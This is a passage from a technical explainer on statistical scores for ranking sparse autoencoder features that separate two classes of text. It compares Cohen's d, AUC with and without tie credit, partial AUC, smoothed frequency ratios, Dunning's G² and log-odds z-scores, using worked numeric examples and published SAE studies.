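This resembles Cohen's d, but the denominator contains variances and no square root. The published equation has the positive class's variance twice, presumably by mistake, and Morise restates it with one variance from each class. Multiplying a feature's values by c multiplies the numerator by c and the denominator by c², so the score is divided by c.

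Suppose that Broad fires at a value of 2 and Medium at 10. Both still have a d of 0.74, but their SDCV scores are

$$s_{\text{Broad}} = \frac{2 \times 0.3}{4 \times 0.33} \approx 0.45, \qquad s_{\text{Medium}} = \frac{10 \times 0.3}{100 \times 0.33} \approx 0.09$$

If Broad's values are multiplied by ten and its decoder direction is divided by ten, the feature still fires on the same texts and the SAE produces the same reconstruction, but Broad's score drops to 0.045 and it ranks below Medium. Rescaling all features by the same factor wouldn't change the order, so the problem arises from differences in strength between features. At equal firing rates, the raw mean difference ranks strong features higher, the SDCV score ranks weak ones higher, and d doesn't depend on strength.

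The score also favours rare features. If all four example features fire at a value of 1, Narrow scores 1.11, Rare 1.01, and Broad and Medium 0.91. For a feature that never fires on negative texts, s equals 1 / (1 − p₁), which is never below 1. A feature that fires on one positive text in 1,000 and no negative texts would outrank Medium, and adding texts to both classes would not change this ranking if the firing rates stayed the same. But the score does not depend on class sizes, because it adds the two variances without weights.

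It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Morise plotted features by their firing rates on harmful and harmless responses, and the features that SDCV ranked highest lay far from the line on which the two rates are equal. Rare features necessarily lie close to that line, so they can't have dominated the top of that ranking. This may be because real features differ in strength and vary from text to text, or because the implementation divided by standard deviations. Morise gives the formula with variances in the appendix, but describes the difference in the main text as normalised by the standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues are similarly ambiguous, since they describe the standard deviation as a guard against outliers but square it in their equation. Dividing by s₁ + s₀ would make the score independent of scale and rank the four features in roughly the same order as d, with Broad and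 Medium at 0.38, Narrow at 0.33 and Rare at 0.07.

The steering results don't settle whether the score is good. On Llama-3.1-8B, SDCV improved success rates in all 12 comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, covering six concepts and two ways of computing the steering direction. The gains ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, with 50 test prompts per concept, so the smallest gain amounts to one prompt. But the baseline was steering directions computed without an SAE, so any reasonable ranking might have produced similar gains. The researchers also tried selecting from 50 to 50,000 of the 131,072 features, and at the upper end the exact order hardly matters. In a more relevant follow-up experiment, they amplified features outside the selected set, and success rates generally fell, though some stayed about the same.

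### A few extreme values

All of these scores use averages, and all but the raw mean difference use variances, which square each value's distance from the average. One extreme text can therefore greatly change a score. Suppose each class has 1,000 texts, Medium has a value of 10 whenever it is active, and its value on one positive text changes from 10 to 3,000. This could happen if pooling failed to skip a start-of-text token in the middle of that text.

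| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Cohen's d | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| SDCV score | 0.091 | 0.0007 |
| Cohen's d on log(1 + value) | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The extra 2,990, spread over 1,000 texts, adds 3 to the positive average, which doubles the mean difference. It also raises the variance on positive texts from 24 to about 9,000, which cuts d to an eighth of its former value and the SDCV score to less than a hundredth. A faulty text can therefore push a feature up one ranking and down another. Extreme values on their own can't produce a high d in classes of this size. A feature that is zero everywhere except on one positive text has a d of 0.04 however large that value is. If the value were 3,000, though, the feature's raw mean difference would equal Medium's original score.

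Extreme values can also be genuine. Suppose Medium's firing rates stay the same, but it fires at 100 instead of 10 on the 5% of positive texts most clearly about the topic. This only moves the positive texts further from the negative ones, yet d falls from 0.74 to 0.49. The Bioconductor chapter demonstrates this with simulated genes. When a subgroup of cells expresses a gene very strongly, d falls even though the two groups are as easy to tell apart as before.

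Taking logarithms before computing d, as geneticists routinely do with expression data, reduces the influence of extreme values. In the example with the faulty text, it restores the original 0.74. But d then depends on scale again, because log(1 + value) behaves differently for a feature with typical values around 0.1 than for one with values around 100. Dividing each feature by its median active value before taking the logarithm avoids this. Capping each feature at a high percentile of its active values also limits extreme values, and it leaves ordinary values unchanged. If a feature's rank changes a lot after taking logarithms or capping, its original score depended on a handful of texts, which are worth reading first.

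## The area under the ROC curve

Logarithms and caps limit the influence of extreme values. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) goes further by ignoring the size of the values and using only their order. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from early work on radar.

### From a moving threshold to a score

Suppose a feature has the following pooled values in a tiny invented sample of four positive and four negative texts.

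| Class | Values |
|---|---|
| Positive | 9, 4, 0, 0 |
| Negative | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

To classify texts with this feature, we choose a threshold and flag every text whose value is at least that high. With a threshold above 9, we flag nothing. At 9 we flag one positive text, at 5 we also flag a negative text, and at 4 we also flag a second positive text. At 0 we flag everything.

The ROC curve plots each of these steps as a point. The horizontal axis shows the share of negative texts flagged (the false positive rate), and the vertical axis shows the share of positive texts flagged (the true positive rate). The points are (0, 0), (0, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) and (1, 1). If we join them with straight lines, the area under the first quarter of the width is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The rest has a width of 0.75 and an average height of 0.75, which adds 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the AUC is 0.625.

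We can get the same number without drawing anything, by comparing every positive text with every negative one. There are 16 pairs. The text with the value 9 wins all four of its comparisons. The text with the value 4 wins three and loses one. Each of the two silent positive texts loses to the 5 and ties with three silent negative texts, and if a tie counts as half a win, each collects 1.5. The total is 10 wins out of 16, or 0.625 again. In general,

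$$\text{AUC} = P(a_1 > a_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_1 = a_0) = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

where a₁ and a₀ are the feature's values on a random positive and a random negative text. U is the total number of wins, known as the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and statisticians use it to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher than in another. With 1,000 texts per class there are a million pairs for every feature, but a computer doesn't have to go through them. It can rank all the texts by value, give tied texts their average rank, add up the ranks of the positive texts and subtract n₁(n₁ + 1)/2. In the example the five zeros share rank 3, so the positive texts' ranks are 3, 3, 6 and 8. Their sum is 20, and 20 − 10 = 10.

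An AUC of 1 means the feature is higher on every positive text than on every negative one, and a feature unrelated to the classes scores about 0.5. A feature with an AUC well below 0.5 tends to be higher on the negative texts, so someone interested in both classes should read both ends of the ranked list.

AUC depends only on the order of a feature's values, so multiplying them by a positive constant or taking their logarithm leaves it unchanged. The faulty text that doubled Medium's mean difference and cut its d to 0.09 raises Medium's AUC by only 0.00005, because the order changes only in that this text now ranks above the 100 negative texts it used to tie with.

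### The link to Cohen's d, and why sparse features break it

For one textbook case, AUC and Cohen's d contain the same information. Suppose the feature's values follow a bell-shaped normal distribution in each class, with the same variance. The difference between a random positive value and a random negative value is then also normal. Measured in standard deviations of the original values, its mean is d and its own standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two values add up. The positive text wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

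$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Cohen's small, medium and large effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) correspond to AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71.

SAE features violate both the normality and equal-variance assumptions. Narrow is active on 10% of positive texts and no negative ones, so most of its values are exactly zero, and its variance is zero in the negative class but not in the positive class. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.63 from its d of 0.47, but its actual AUC is 0.55. For Broad and Medium, the formula predicts 0.70, but both have an actual AUC of 0.65.

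The error can change a ranking. A dense feature with normally distributed values and a d of 0.36 has an AUC of 0.60. This feature ranks below Narrow by d but above it by AUC.

### AUC for a feature that is often silent

Sorting the pairs into four cases gives a formula that does fit sparse features. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the firing rates on positive and negative texts. A is the AUC among only the texts on which the feature is active, so it measures whether the feature fires more strongly on positive texts when it fires.

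| Feature active on | Share of pairs | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | p₁p₀ | A |
| Only the positive text | p₁(1 − p₀) | 1 |
| Only the negative text | (1 − p₁)p₀ | 0 |
| Neither text | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₀) | ½ |

Multiplying each share by its credit, adding the results and collecting terms gives

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2} + p_1 p_0\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

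For the small sample above, p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.25. Among the active texts, 9 is greater than 5 and 4 is less than 5, so A is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, as before.

On/off features always fire at the same strength, so A is ½ and the last term is zero. Broad and Medium both score 0.65, since each has a gap of 30 percentage points between its firing rates. Narrow scores 0.55 and Rare scores 0.5025. Like d with equal classes, AUC doesn't distinguish a feature that misses few positive texts from one that seldom fires on negative texts.

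The last term also shows when a feature's strength can matter. If Broad always fired more strongly on positive texts than on negative ones, A would be 1 and the AUC would rise from 0.65 to 0.92. The same change would raise Medium's AUC only from 0.65 to 0.67, because both texts activate it in just 4% of pairs. For Narrow, the term is always zero. The earlier feature that fires on 30% of texts in each class, but more strongly on positive ones, has an A of 1 but an AUC of only 0.545. For sparse features, then, AUC mostly measures the difference in firing rates, even though it uses the full values.

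A cut-off such as the AUC of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required can therefore remove precise features that fire rarely. When p₀ is zero, the AUC is ½ + p₁/2, so this cut-off removes every feature that never fires on negative texts and fires on fewer than 20% of positive ones. If the positive texts were recipes and 15% of them were for baking, a perfect detector of baking recipes would fail. Ma and colleagues' other effect-size cut-off, a d of at least 0.3, is far more lenient and admits such features from a firing rate of about 4%. At a firing rate of 20%, such a feature has a d of 0.71.

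The cut-offs can affect which features are selected more than the ranking does. Ma and colleagues classify 78 features for Gemma-2-9B on mathematical solutions instead of the usual 100, presumably because none of the other 16,306 passed the cut-offs. For finding specific features, it is better to rank first and apply an AUC cut-off late, or not at all.

### The shape of the curve

Narrow's ROC curve starts at the origin and rises straight up to (0, 0.1), because the highest threshold that flags anything flags 10% of positive texts and no negative ones. It then runs in a straight line to (1, 1). The area under the curve is the average of 0.1 and 1, which is 0.55.

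No threshold corresponds to a point in the middle of that line. The feature is zero on all the remaining texts, so a threshold of zero flags them all at once. The only way to reach the middle of the line is to flag some of those texts at random. Flagging half of them, for example, gives a false positive rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 10% + 45% = 55%.

Most of Narrow's score comes from that line. Out of every 100 pairs, it wins 10 and ties 90, and the ties contribute 45 of its 55 points. The curve's vertical start shows that the feature is perfectly reliable when it fires, but this can't be read from the score. Broad is an on/off feature, so its curve runs in a straight line to (0.6, 0.9) and then in a flatter line to (1, 1). Even its strictest threshold flags 60% of negative texts. Medium's curve is the mirror image of Broad's, with its corner at (0.1, 0.4).

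### What happens without credit for ties

With so many tied pairs, the tie rule matters a great deal. The formula that Ma and colleagues print in their appendix is

$$\text{AUC}_i = P\left(a_{i}^{\text{R}} > a_{i}^{\text{NR}}\right)$$

with R for reasoning texts and NR for non-reasoning texts. It counts strict wins only. Under this formula, a feature that is silent on all negative texts scores p₁ instead of ½ + p₁/2. The table compares the two versions, with two uninformative features added.

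| Feature | Ties count half | Ties count nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Narrow | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Rare | 0.5025 | 0.005 |
| Always active, strength unrelated to class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never active | 0.50 | 0 |

Without credit for ties, an uninformative feature that is always active would outrank all four examples. The score could never exceed p₁, because a positive text on which the feature is silent can't score higher than a negative text. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore remove every feature that fires on fewer than 60% of positive texts, whereas the limit is 20% when ties receive credit.

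The printed formula may be shorthand, since software that computes the area under a curve with straight lines between its points automatically counts ties as half. The published averages are consistent with either rule. The 100 features that Ma and colleagues ranked highest by AUC, at one layer of a Gemma 3 model, had a mean d of 0.830 and a mean AUC of 0.667. For normal distributions, that d would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72, but sparsity and a strict tie rule would each lower the AUC.

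A feature that never fires can be used to check whether ranking code handles ties correctly. It should score 0.5, and a score of 0 means the code ignores ties. Swapping the class labels is another check, because the AUCs before and after the swap should add up to 1.

### Rare classes and partial AUC

AUC compares one positive text with one negative text, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Ma and colleagues call it "robust to class imbalance" for this reason. If we add 9,000 more negative texts of the same kind, p₀ and A should stay about the same, and so should the AUC. The earlier sample had one hit among 100 positive texts and none among 9,900 negative ones. Its d was about 1.0, but its AUC is 0.505.

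The drawback is that AUC doesn't measure how likely a flagged text is to be positive. In the earlier example where 1% of texts are positive, 1.5% of the texts that Broad flags are positive, compared with 3.9% for Medium and 100% for Narrow. Yet Broad and Medium have the same AUC, and Narrow's is lower. This happens because AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including rates of 50% or 80%, which are too high for finding a rare property.

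One remedy is the partial AUC, the area under the curve up to some maximum false positive rate. Dividing this area by the maximum rate gives the average true positive rate over that range, which is easier to interpret. With a limit of 10%, Narrow's curve starts at a height of 0.1 and rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the average is 14.5%. Broad's curve rises from zero to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.15, for an average of 7.5%.

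| Feature | Full AUC | Average true positive rate, limit of 10% | Average true positive rate, limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.65 | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Medium | 0.65 | 20% | 2% |
| Narrow | 0.55 | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rare | 0.5025 | 5.5% | 1% |
| Unrelated to the class | 0.50 | 5% | 0.5% |

Medium now beats Broad at both limits. At the stricter limit Narrow comes first by a wide margin, and even Rare passes Broad.

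The false positive rate limit for a partial AUC should depend on the intended use. If 1% of texts are positive and a feature finds a tenth of them, half of the texts it flags will be negative at a false positive rate of only 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.1%. With 1,000 negative texts, 0.1% is a single text, so a partial AUC with that limit would depend on one or two unusual examples. Estimating it reliably takes many more negative texts than estimating the full AUC. Negative texts are usually easy to collect, so the larger sample mainly requires more computation.

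A partial AUC also includes credit for ties. Broad's entries of 7.5% and 0.75% come entirely from the assumption of flagging a random subset of its active texts, because an on/off feature has no threshold that flags so few. If Broad's activation varied in strength, there would be real thresholds that flag that few texts, and its partial AUC could be much higher or lower.

### Choosing the best single feature in AxBench

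AxBench, the benchmark in which Wu and colleagues selected SAE features by AUC, is a large test of how well such selection works. It includes 500 concepts for each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept is a description of an SAE feature, written by a language model based on texts that activate the feature. The simplest SAE method takes the feature whose description supplied the concept. SAE-A instead takes the feature with the highest AUC on the 144 training texts, half of them positive.

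Wu and colleagues then measured detection on about 72 separate texts per concept. Unlike the training texts, these included "hard negatives". A language model listed words related to the concept that also have another meaning, then wrote responses using the other meaning. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money. A feature for the word "bank" could do very well on the training texts but fail on the hard negatives.

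| Method | What it uses | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Direction between the classes' average raw activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Classifier on raw activations | 0.940 |
| Prompting | A language model's rating of the text | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | SAE feature with the highest training AUC | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE | SAE feature that supplied the concept | 0.695 |

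Selecting features by AUC raised the average score from 0.695 to 0.917. If the features never fired on negative texts, these scores would correspond to average firing rates of 39% and 83% on positive texts. Real features do fire on some negative texts, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often the original features missed their own concepts. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the original features' weak result to their automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader meanings.

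With the same labels, a simple difference in average activations did better than the best SAE feature, and a classifier that only counts words did about as well. SAE-A beat the word-count classifier at two of the four layers and lost to it at the other two. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept and switched to F1, the order of the methods changed little. The AUC isn't biased against sparse features here, because it counts each tie as half a win, which is what guessing would score on average. A method that assigns every text a different value therefore gains an advantage only if those values carry information about the class.

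The test also doesn't show that SAE-A found the right feature in each case. An on/off feature's AUC on 144 texts moves in steps of 1/144 ≈ 0.007, so several of an SAE's thousands of features could easily tie for the highest AUC. The training negatives were also easy to tell apart from the positives, because they mixed general text, code and mathematics, while the positives for each concept all came from the genre that fitted it. A feature for the genre could therefore score well on some concepts. Finally, a language model wrote the positive texts as responses that had to include the concept. In ordinary text, where a concept may come up only in passing, the same features would probably fire on fewer positive texts.

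### Why a suitable feature may miss part of its class

A low AUC can mean that a feature has little to do with the concept, or that it responds to the concept in only some of the texts. Researchers have described at least three ways the latter happens.

Feature splitting can push useful features below an AUC cut-off. Suppose a recipe feature fires on 90% of recipes and no other texts, which gives it an AUC of 0.95. It then splits into ten features, for categories such as baking, soups and salads, that each cover a different tenth of those recipes. Each of the ten fires on 9% of all recipes and has an AUC of 0.545, so a cut-off of 0.6 would remove them all. A combined feature that fires whenever any of the ten does would also have an AUC of 0.95.

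In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues first studied, the general feature still exists but doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires there. Ma and colleagues mention a feature for the word "short" that fires in place of a broader one for words starting with "s". Absorption happens because training limits how many features can be active. Reconstructing an algebra token from separate mathematics and algebra features takes two active features, but the algebra feature is enough if its direction already includes the mathematics direction.

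Suppose the mathematics feature would fire on 90% of mathematical texts, but 40% of these texts are about algebra and the algebra feature absorbs all of those. The firing rate drops to 54% and the AUC from 0.95 to 0.77. Max pooling reduces this effect, because the mathematics feature still counts as active on an algebra text if it fires on any one of the text's tokens. Last-token pooling does not. Absorption is hard to notice from the texts on which the mathematics feature is most active, because they will all be about mathematics, as expected.

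Some features miss relevant texts for no obvious reason. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it, and they measured it in four steps:

1. They searched two million tokens of text for 15 passages that activate the feature, and cut each down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
2. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description of the feature, and had it write ten similar ones.
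3. They ran the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. They recorded the share of new passages on which the feature fired.

The method deliberately omits the feature's description, so it tests the feature itself rather than a summary of it. In early trials, including a description made the feature less likely to fire on the new texts, apparently because automatic descriptions were sometimes too general.

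Tian and colleagues tested features from a million-feature SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B on new texts that imitated each feature's real examples. Most of the features had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters checked 62 texts on which features had failed to fire. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and said the same of 83% of other real examples, so poor imitations don't explain the failures.

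Those 82 are only 6% of the interpretable features, but the tested features were not a random sample. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those with fewer than 15 examples and those that often stopped firing once the surrounding text was cut away. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Features that need a long context, as a feature for a style of argument might, could be more or less sensitive than the ones they tested.

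Sensitivity also differs from the firing rate on the positive class. If the positive class is recipes and a tenth of them are for baking, a baking feature that fires on every baking recipe has perfect sensitivity but an AUC of 0.55. A recipe feature with a sensitivity of 20% would have an AUC of around 0.6 because it misses most of the recipes it should fire on. The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to read the positive texts on which the feature doesn't fire. If they share a subtopic, splitting or absorption is likely, and the next step is to look for another feature that fires on them. If they look just like the texts on which it fires, the feature probably has low sensitivity.

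Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, both in Gemma SAEs with 65,000 to a million features and across seven other designs. Similarly, in AxBench, the features that supplied the concepts had a mean AUC of 0.735 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the SAE had 16,000 features, and 0.631 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where it had 131,000. The models and layers also differ, so this is weak evidence about width. When features were selected by AUC instead, both layers reached 0.924, so the larger SAE did contain features that detected the concepts well, even though the descriptions belonged to other features.

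## Frequency ratios and log-odds

For an on/off feature, the AUC depends only on the difference between the two firing rates. We can therefore skip the ROC curve and compare the rates directly, and subtraction is only one way to do that:

$$\text{difference: } p_1 - p_0 \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{log ratio: } \log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad \text{odds ratio: } \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

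The odds that a feature fires are the probability that it fires divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the feature Medium, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 on positive texts and 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 on negative texts.

| Feature | Difference | Ratio | Log ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 points | 1.5 | 0.58 | 6 |
| Medium | 30 points | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Narrow | 10 points | infinite | infinite | infinite |
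| Rare | 0.5 points | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The frequency ratio distinguishes Medium from Broad, but AUC and the equal-class d do not. That suits someone who wants few false alarms, but it depends on counting firings instead of silences. Broad is silent on 40% of negative texts and 10% of positive ones, so its ratio of silences is four, the same as Medium's ratio of firings. The odds ratio treats firing and silence alike, so it is 6 for both features. For features that rarely fire in either class, the frequency ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal.

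Taking the logarithm of the frequency ratio leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scale symmetrical around zero. Ratios of 4 and 1/4 represent equally strong preferences for opposite classes, and their base-2 logarithms are 2 and −2.

### Adding a constant

Narrow finds twenty times as many positive texts as Rare, yet both have an infinite ratio. Ma and colleagues, who used the frequency ratio as a check on their ranking by d, avoid this by adding 0.01 to both rates:

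$$\text{smoothed ratio} = \frac{p_1 + 0.01}{p_0 + 0.01}$$

They count a feature as active on a text if its maximum activation on that text passes the adaptive threshold described earlier. Narrow now scores 0.11 / 0.01 = 11, Medium 0.41 / 0.11 ≈ 3.7, Rare 0.015 / 0.01 = 1.50 and Broad 0.91 / 0.61 ≈ 1.49. The highest possible score is 1.01 / 0.01 = 101, for a feature that fires on every positive text and no negative one.

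The value 0.01 is a choice, and other values put the features in a different order.

| Constant | Broad | Medium | Narrow | Rare | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.05 | Medium, Narrow, Broad, Rare |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 3.73 | 11 | 1.50 | Narrow, Medium, Rare, Broad |
| 0.001 | 1.50 | 3.97 | 101 | 6.0 | Narrow, Rare, Medium, Broad |

With a constant ε, a feature that never fires on negative texts scores 1 + p₁/ε. To outrank Medium, it must fire on more than 15% of positive texts when ε is 0.1, 2.7% when ε is 0.01, and 0.3% when ε is 0.001. The value of ε is worth choosing deliberately because it sets how often a perfectly precise feature must fire to count as a good one, even if ε was added only to prevent division by zero.

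Ma and colleagues found that the frequency ratio selected largely the same features as d and AUC. The top 100 features by ratio had the same mean d and mean AUC, to three decimal places, as the top 100 by AUC. This is weak evidence that the choice of score doesn't matter, because features had to pass cut-offs on d, AUC and statistical significance before being ranked. Perhaps only slightly more than 100 features passed, in which case the top 100 would have been nearly the same under any ranking.

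### High ratios from a handful of texts

When there are thousands of features, some will have high ratios by luck. Suppose all 16,384 features of an SAE fire on 0.1% of texts in both classes, so none is related to the property. With 1,000 texts per class, each feature fires on one text per class on average. The chance that a feature fires on none of the 1,000 negative texts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 36.8%, and the chance that it fires on three or more positive texts is about 8.0%. Both happen for 0.368 × 0.080 ≈ 2.95% of features, or about 480.

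Without smoothing, these 480 features have infinite ratios, and so do about 3,300 others that fire on only one or two positive texts. With a constant of 0.001, each of the 480 scores at least 4.0 and outranks Medium. With a constant of 0.01, a feature would have to fire by chance on 28 positive texts to outrank Medium, which practically never happens. About 22 of the 480 fire on five or more positive texts, so they look at least as good as Rare on counts alone. Correcting for the number of features tested would prevent some of these mistakes.

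A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a feature's true firing rate on negative texts is q, it stays silent on n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a feature that fires on none of 1,000 negative texts could still have a true negative rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Narrow's true ratio could then be as low as 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33, even if its positive rate is exactly right. That is still high, but at a 0.3% rate Narrow would fire on about 300 of the 99,000 negative texts in the earlier example, compared with 100 positive ones. Rare's ratio could be as low as 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7, and its positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from only five texts. Lowering the upper limit on a feature's negative rate to 0.1% requires about 3,000 negative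 texts with no firings.

### Remedies from the study of word counts

People who compare the vocabularies of two sets of documents have long had the same problem, because most words are rare. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) illustrates it with U.S. Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Common words such as "to" and "the" dominated when words were ranked by the difference between the two parties' usage rates, while obscure words dominated when they were ranked by log-odds ratio. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but the odds of using "April", a less informative word, were 7.4 times as high.

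Sampling noise causes the errors in both lists. It is largest for common words in a difference of rates and for rare words in a log ratio. The same applies to SAE features. Suppose a feature fires at random on half of all texts, with 1,000 texts per class. The difference in its firing rate between the classes has a standard error of √(0.25/1000 + 0.25/1000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points, so it exceeds Rare's 0.5 points about 40% of the time.

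Monroe and colleagues found two popular fixes unsatisfactory. Adding a small constant to every count left obscure words at the top. With a minimum count, the most extreme scores still tend to come from words that barely meet it. In the SAE with 16,384 uninformative features, a minimum of five firings would keep the 22 that resemble Rare. Removing common words from the ranking by hand can discard useful ones. For example, a standard list of words to ignore includes "her", which matters a great deal in speeches about abortion.

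#### Dunning's likelihood ratio

*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) offers an older remedy, which measures how strong the evidence in the counts is against a single shared rate. Many standard tests assume that counts roughly follow a normal distribution, but this assumption fails for rare events. If we expect a word to appear 0.01 times in 100 words, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%, but the normal approximation puts it at less than one in 10²².

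Dunning avoids this by computing the probability of the counts directly. If a feature is active on k₁ of n₁ positive texts and k₀ of n₀ negative ones, the score is

$$G^2 = 2\left[\ln L(p_1,k_1,n_1) + \ln L(p_0,k_0,n_0) - \ln L(p,k_1,n_1) - \ln L(p,k_0,n_0)\right]$$

with L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and the shared rate p = (k₁ + k₀) / (n₁ + n₀). The first two terms use a separate rate for each class, and the last two use the shared rate. For Narrow, the shared rate is 5%. The four logarithms are −325.1, 0, −345.7 and −51.3, so G² = 2 × (−325.1 + 345.7 + 51.3) ≈ 144. Medium and Broad both score 253, Rare scores 6.9, and a feature with three lucky firings scores 4.2.

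The score is never negative, so a researcher has to check separately which class has the higher rate. In a later blog post, *Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (2008) lists uses of the method ranging from identifying authors to recommending music. Most of them involve finding useful features in large amounts of data.

People often convert G² to a probability using the chi-squared distribution, but the result is unreliable when a feature has fired only a few times. Rare's G² of 6.9 converts to 0.8%. If Rare fired equally often in both classes, each of its five firings would be equally likely to land in either one, and the probability of all five landing in the same class would be 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6%. Fisher's exact test also computes a probability by counting possible outcomes. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* compares Fisher's test with Dunning's method on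 word associations between languages. Ranking features by G² doesn't require converting it to a probability.

#### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues divide the log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error. They also use a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the data. They designed the method for words, but it also works for features if we count the texts on which a feature is active and those on which it is inactive.

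1. Add half a text to each count. The positive class now has 100.5 active and 900.5 silent texts, and the negative class has 0.5 active and 1,000.5 silent texts.
2. Compute the log-odds ratio: ln(100.5 / 900.5) − ln(0.5 / 1000.5) = −2.19 + 7.60 = 5.41.
3. Estimate its variance by adding up the reciprocals of the four counts: 1/100.5 + 1/900.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/1000.5 ≈ 2.01. The standard deviation is √2.01 ≈ 1.42.
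4. Divide: z = 5.41 / 1.42 ≈ 3.8.

Monroe and colleagues also give a shorter variance formula for words. It leaves out the two counts of all other words, one for each class, because any single word makes up a tiny share of the total. A feature like Broad is active on most texts, so we need all four counts: the active and inactive texts in each class.

In the Senate speeches, this z-score produced much more sensible lists. Republican words centred on babies and the details of a disputed procedure, and Democratic words on women and their right to choose, although "the" and "of" still ranked too high. The R package *tidylo*, by Silge and Schnoebelen, implements the weighted log-odds.

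The table compares the scores for 1,000 texts per class. Its last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, which we get by subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the log-odds ratio and exponentiating the result.

| Feature | Smoothed ratio | G² | z | Lower limit of odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.49 | 253 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 3.73 | 253 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
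| Narrow | 11 | 144 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Rare | 1.50 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Three lucky firings | 1.30 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

G² and z put Narrow below Broad and Medium because they measure how sure we can be that the rates differ, not how large the difference is, and a difference is easier to establish for features that fire often. Doubling every count doubles G² even though the firing rates stay the same, so in a very large sample a common feature with a trivial difference can outrank Narrow.

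Narrow's z also depends heavily on the prior, because nearly all of its variance comes from the imaginary half text. Replacing 0.5 with 0.01, which Monroe and colleagues mention as an example of a very weak prior, lowers z from 3.8 to 0.9. Using 100 imaginary texts per class, five of them active to match Narrow's overall rate, raises z to 6.8. The variance formula assumes that the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, which can't be true when a real count is zero. Features that never fire on negative texts are common in a sparse SAE, so G² seems the safer test of whether a difference is real.

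The lower limit seems better for sorting. It puts Narrow first and gives Rare a value below 1, which means Rare may fire more often in negative texts. The lower limit depends on the imaginary counts too, so a researcher should choose them before looking at the results.

### When one class is much smaller

The noise in a firing rate depends on the number of texts in that class, so when the classes are unequal, most of the noise in the comparison comes from the smaller one. In a sample of 100 positive and 9,900 negative texts, the standard error of Medium's positive rate is √(0.24 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points, and that of its negative rate is 0.3 points. Another 90,000 negative texts would barely reduce the variance of the comparison, while another 100 positive texts would cut it almost in half.

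Ratios are especially unreliable when one class is small. If 16,384 features again fire on 0.1% of texts in both classes, about 1,560 of them will fire on at least one of 100 positive texts. A single firing sets p₁ to 1%, so these features have raw ratios of around 10 or more, well above Medium's 4. If the negative class is the small one, rates of zero become unreliable instead. By the rule of three, a feature that never fires on 100 negative texts could still have a true firing rate of 3%.

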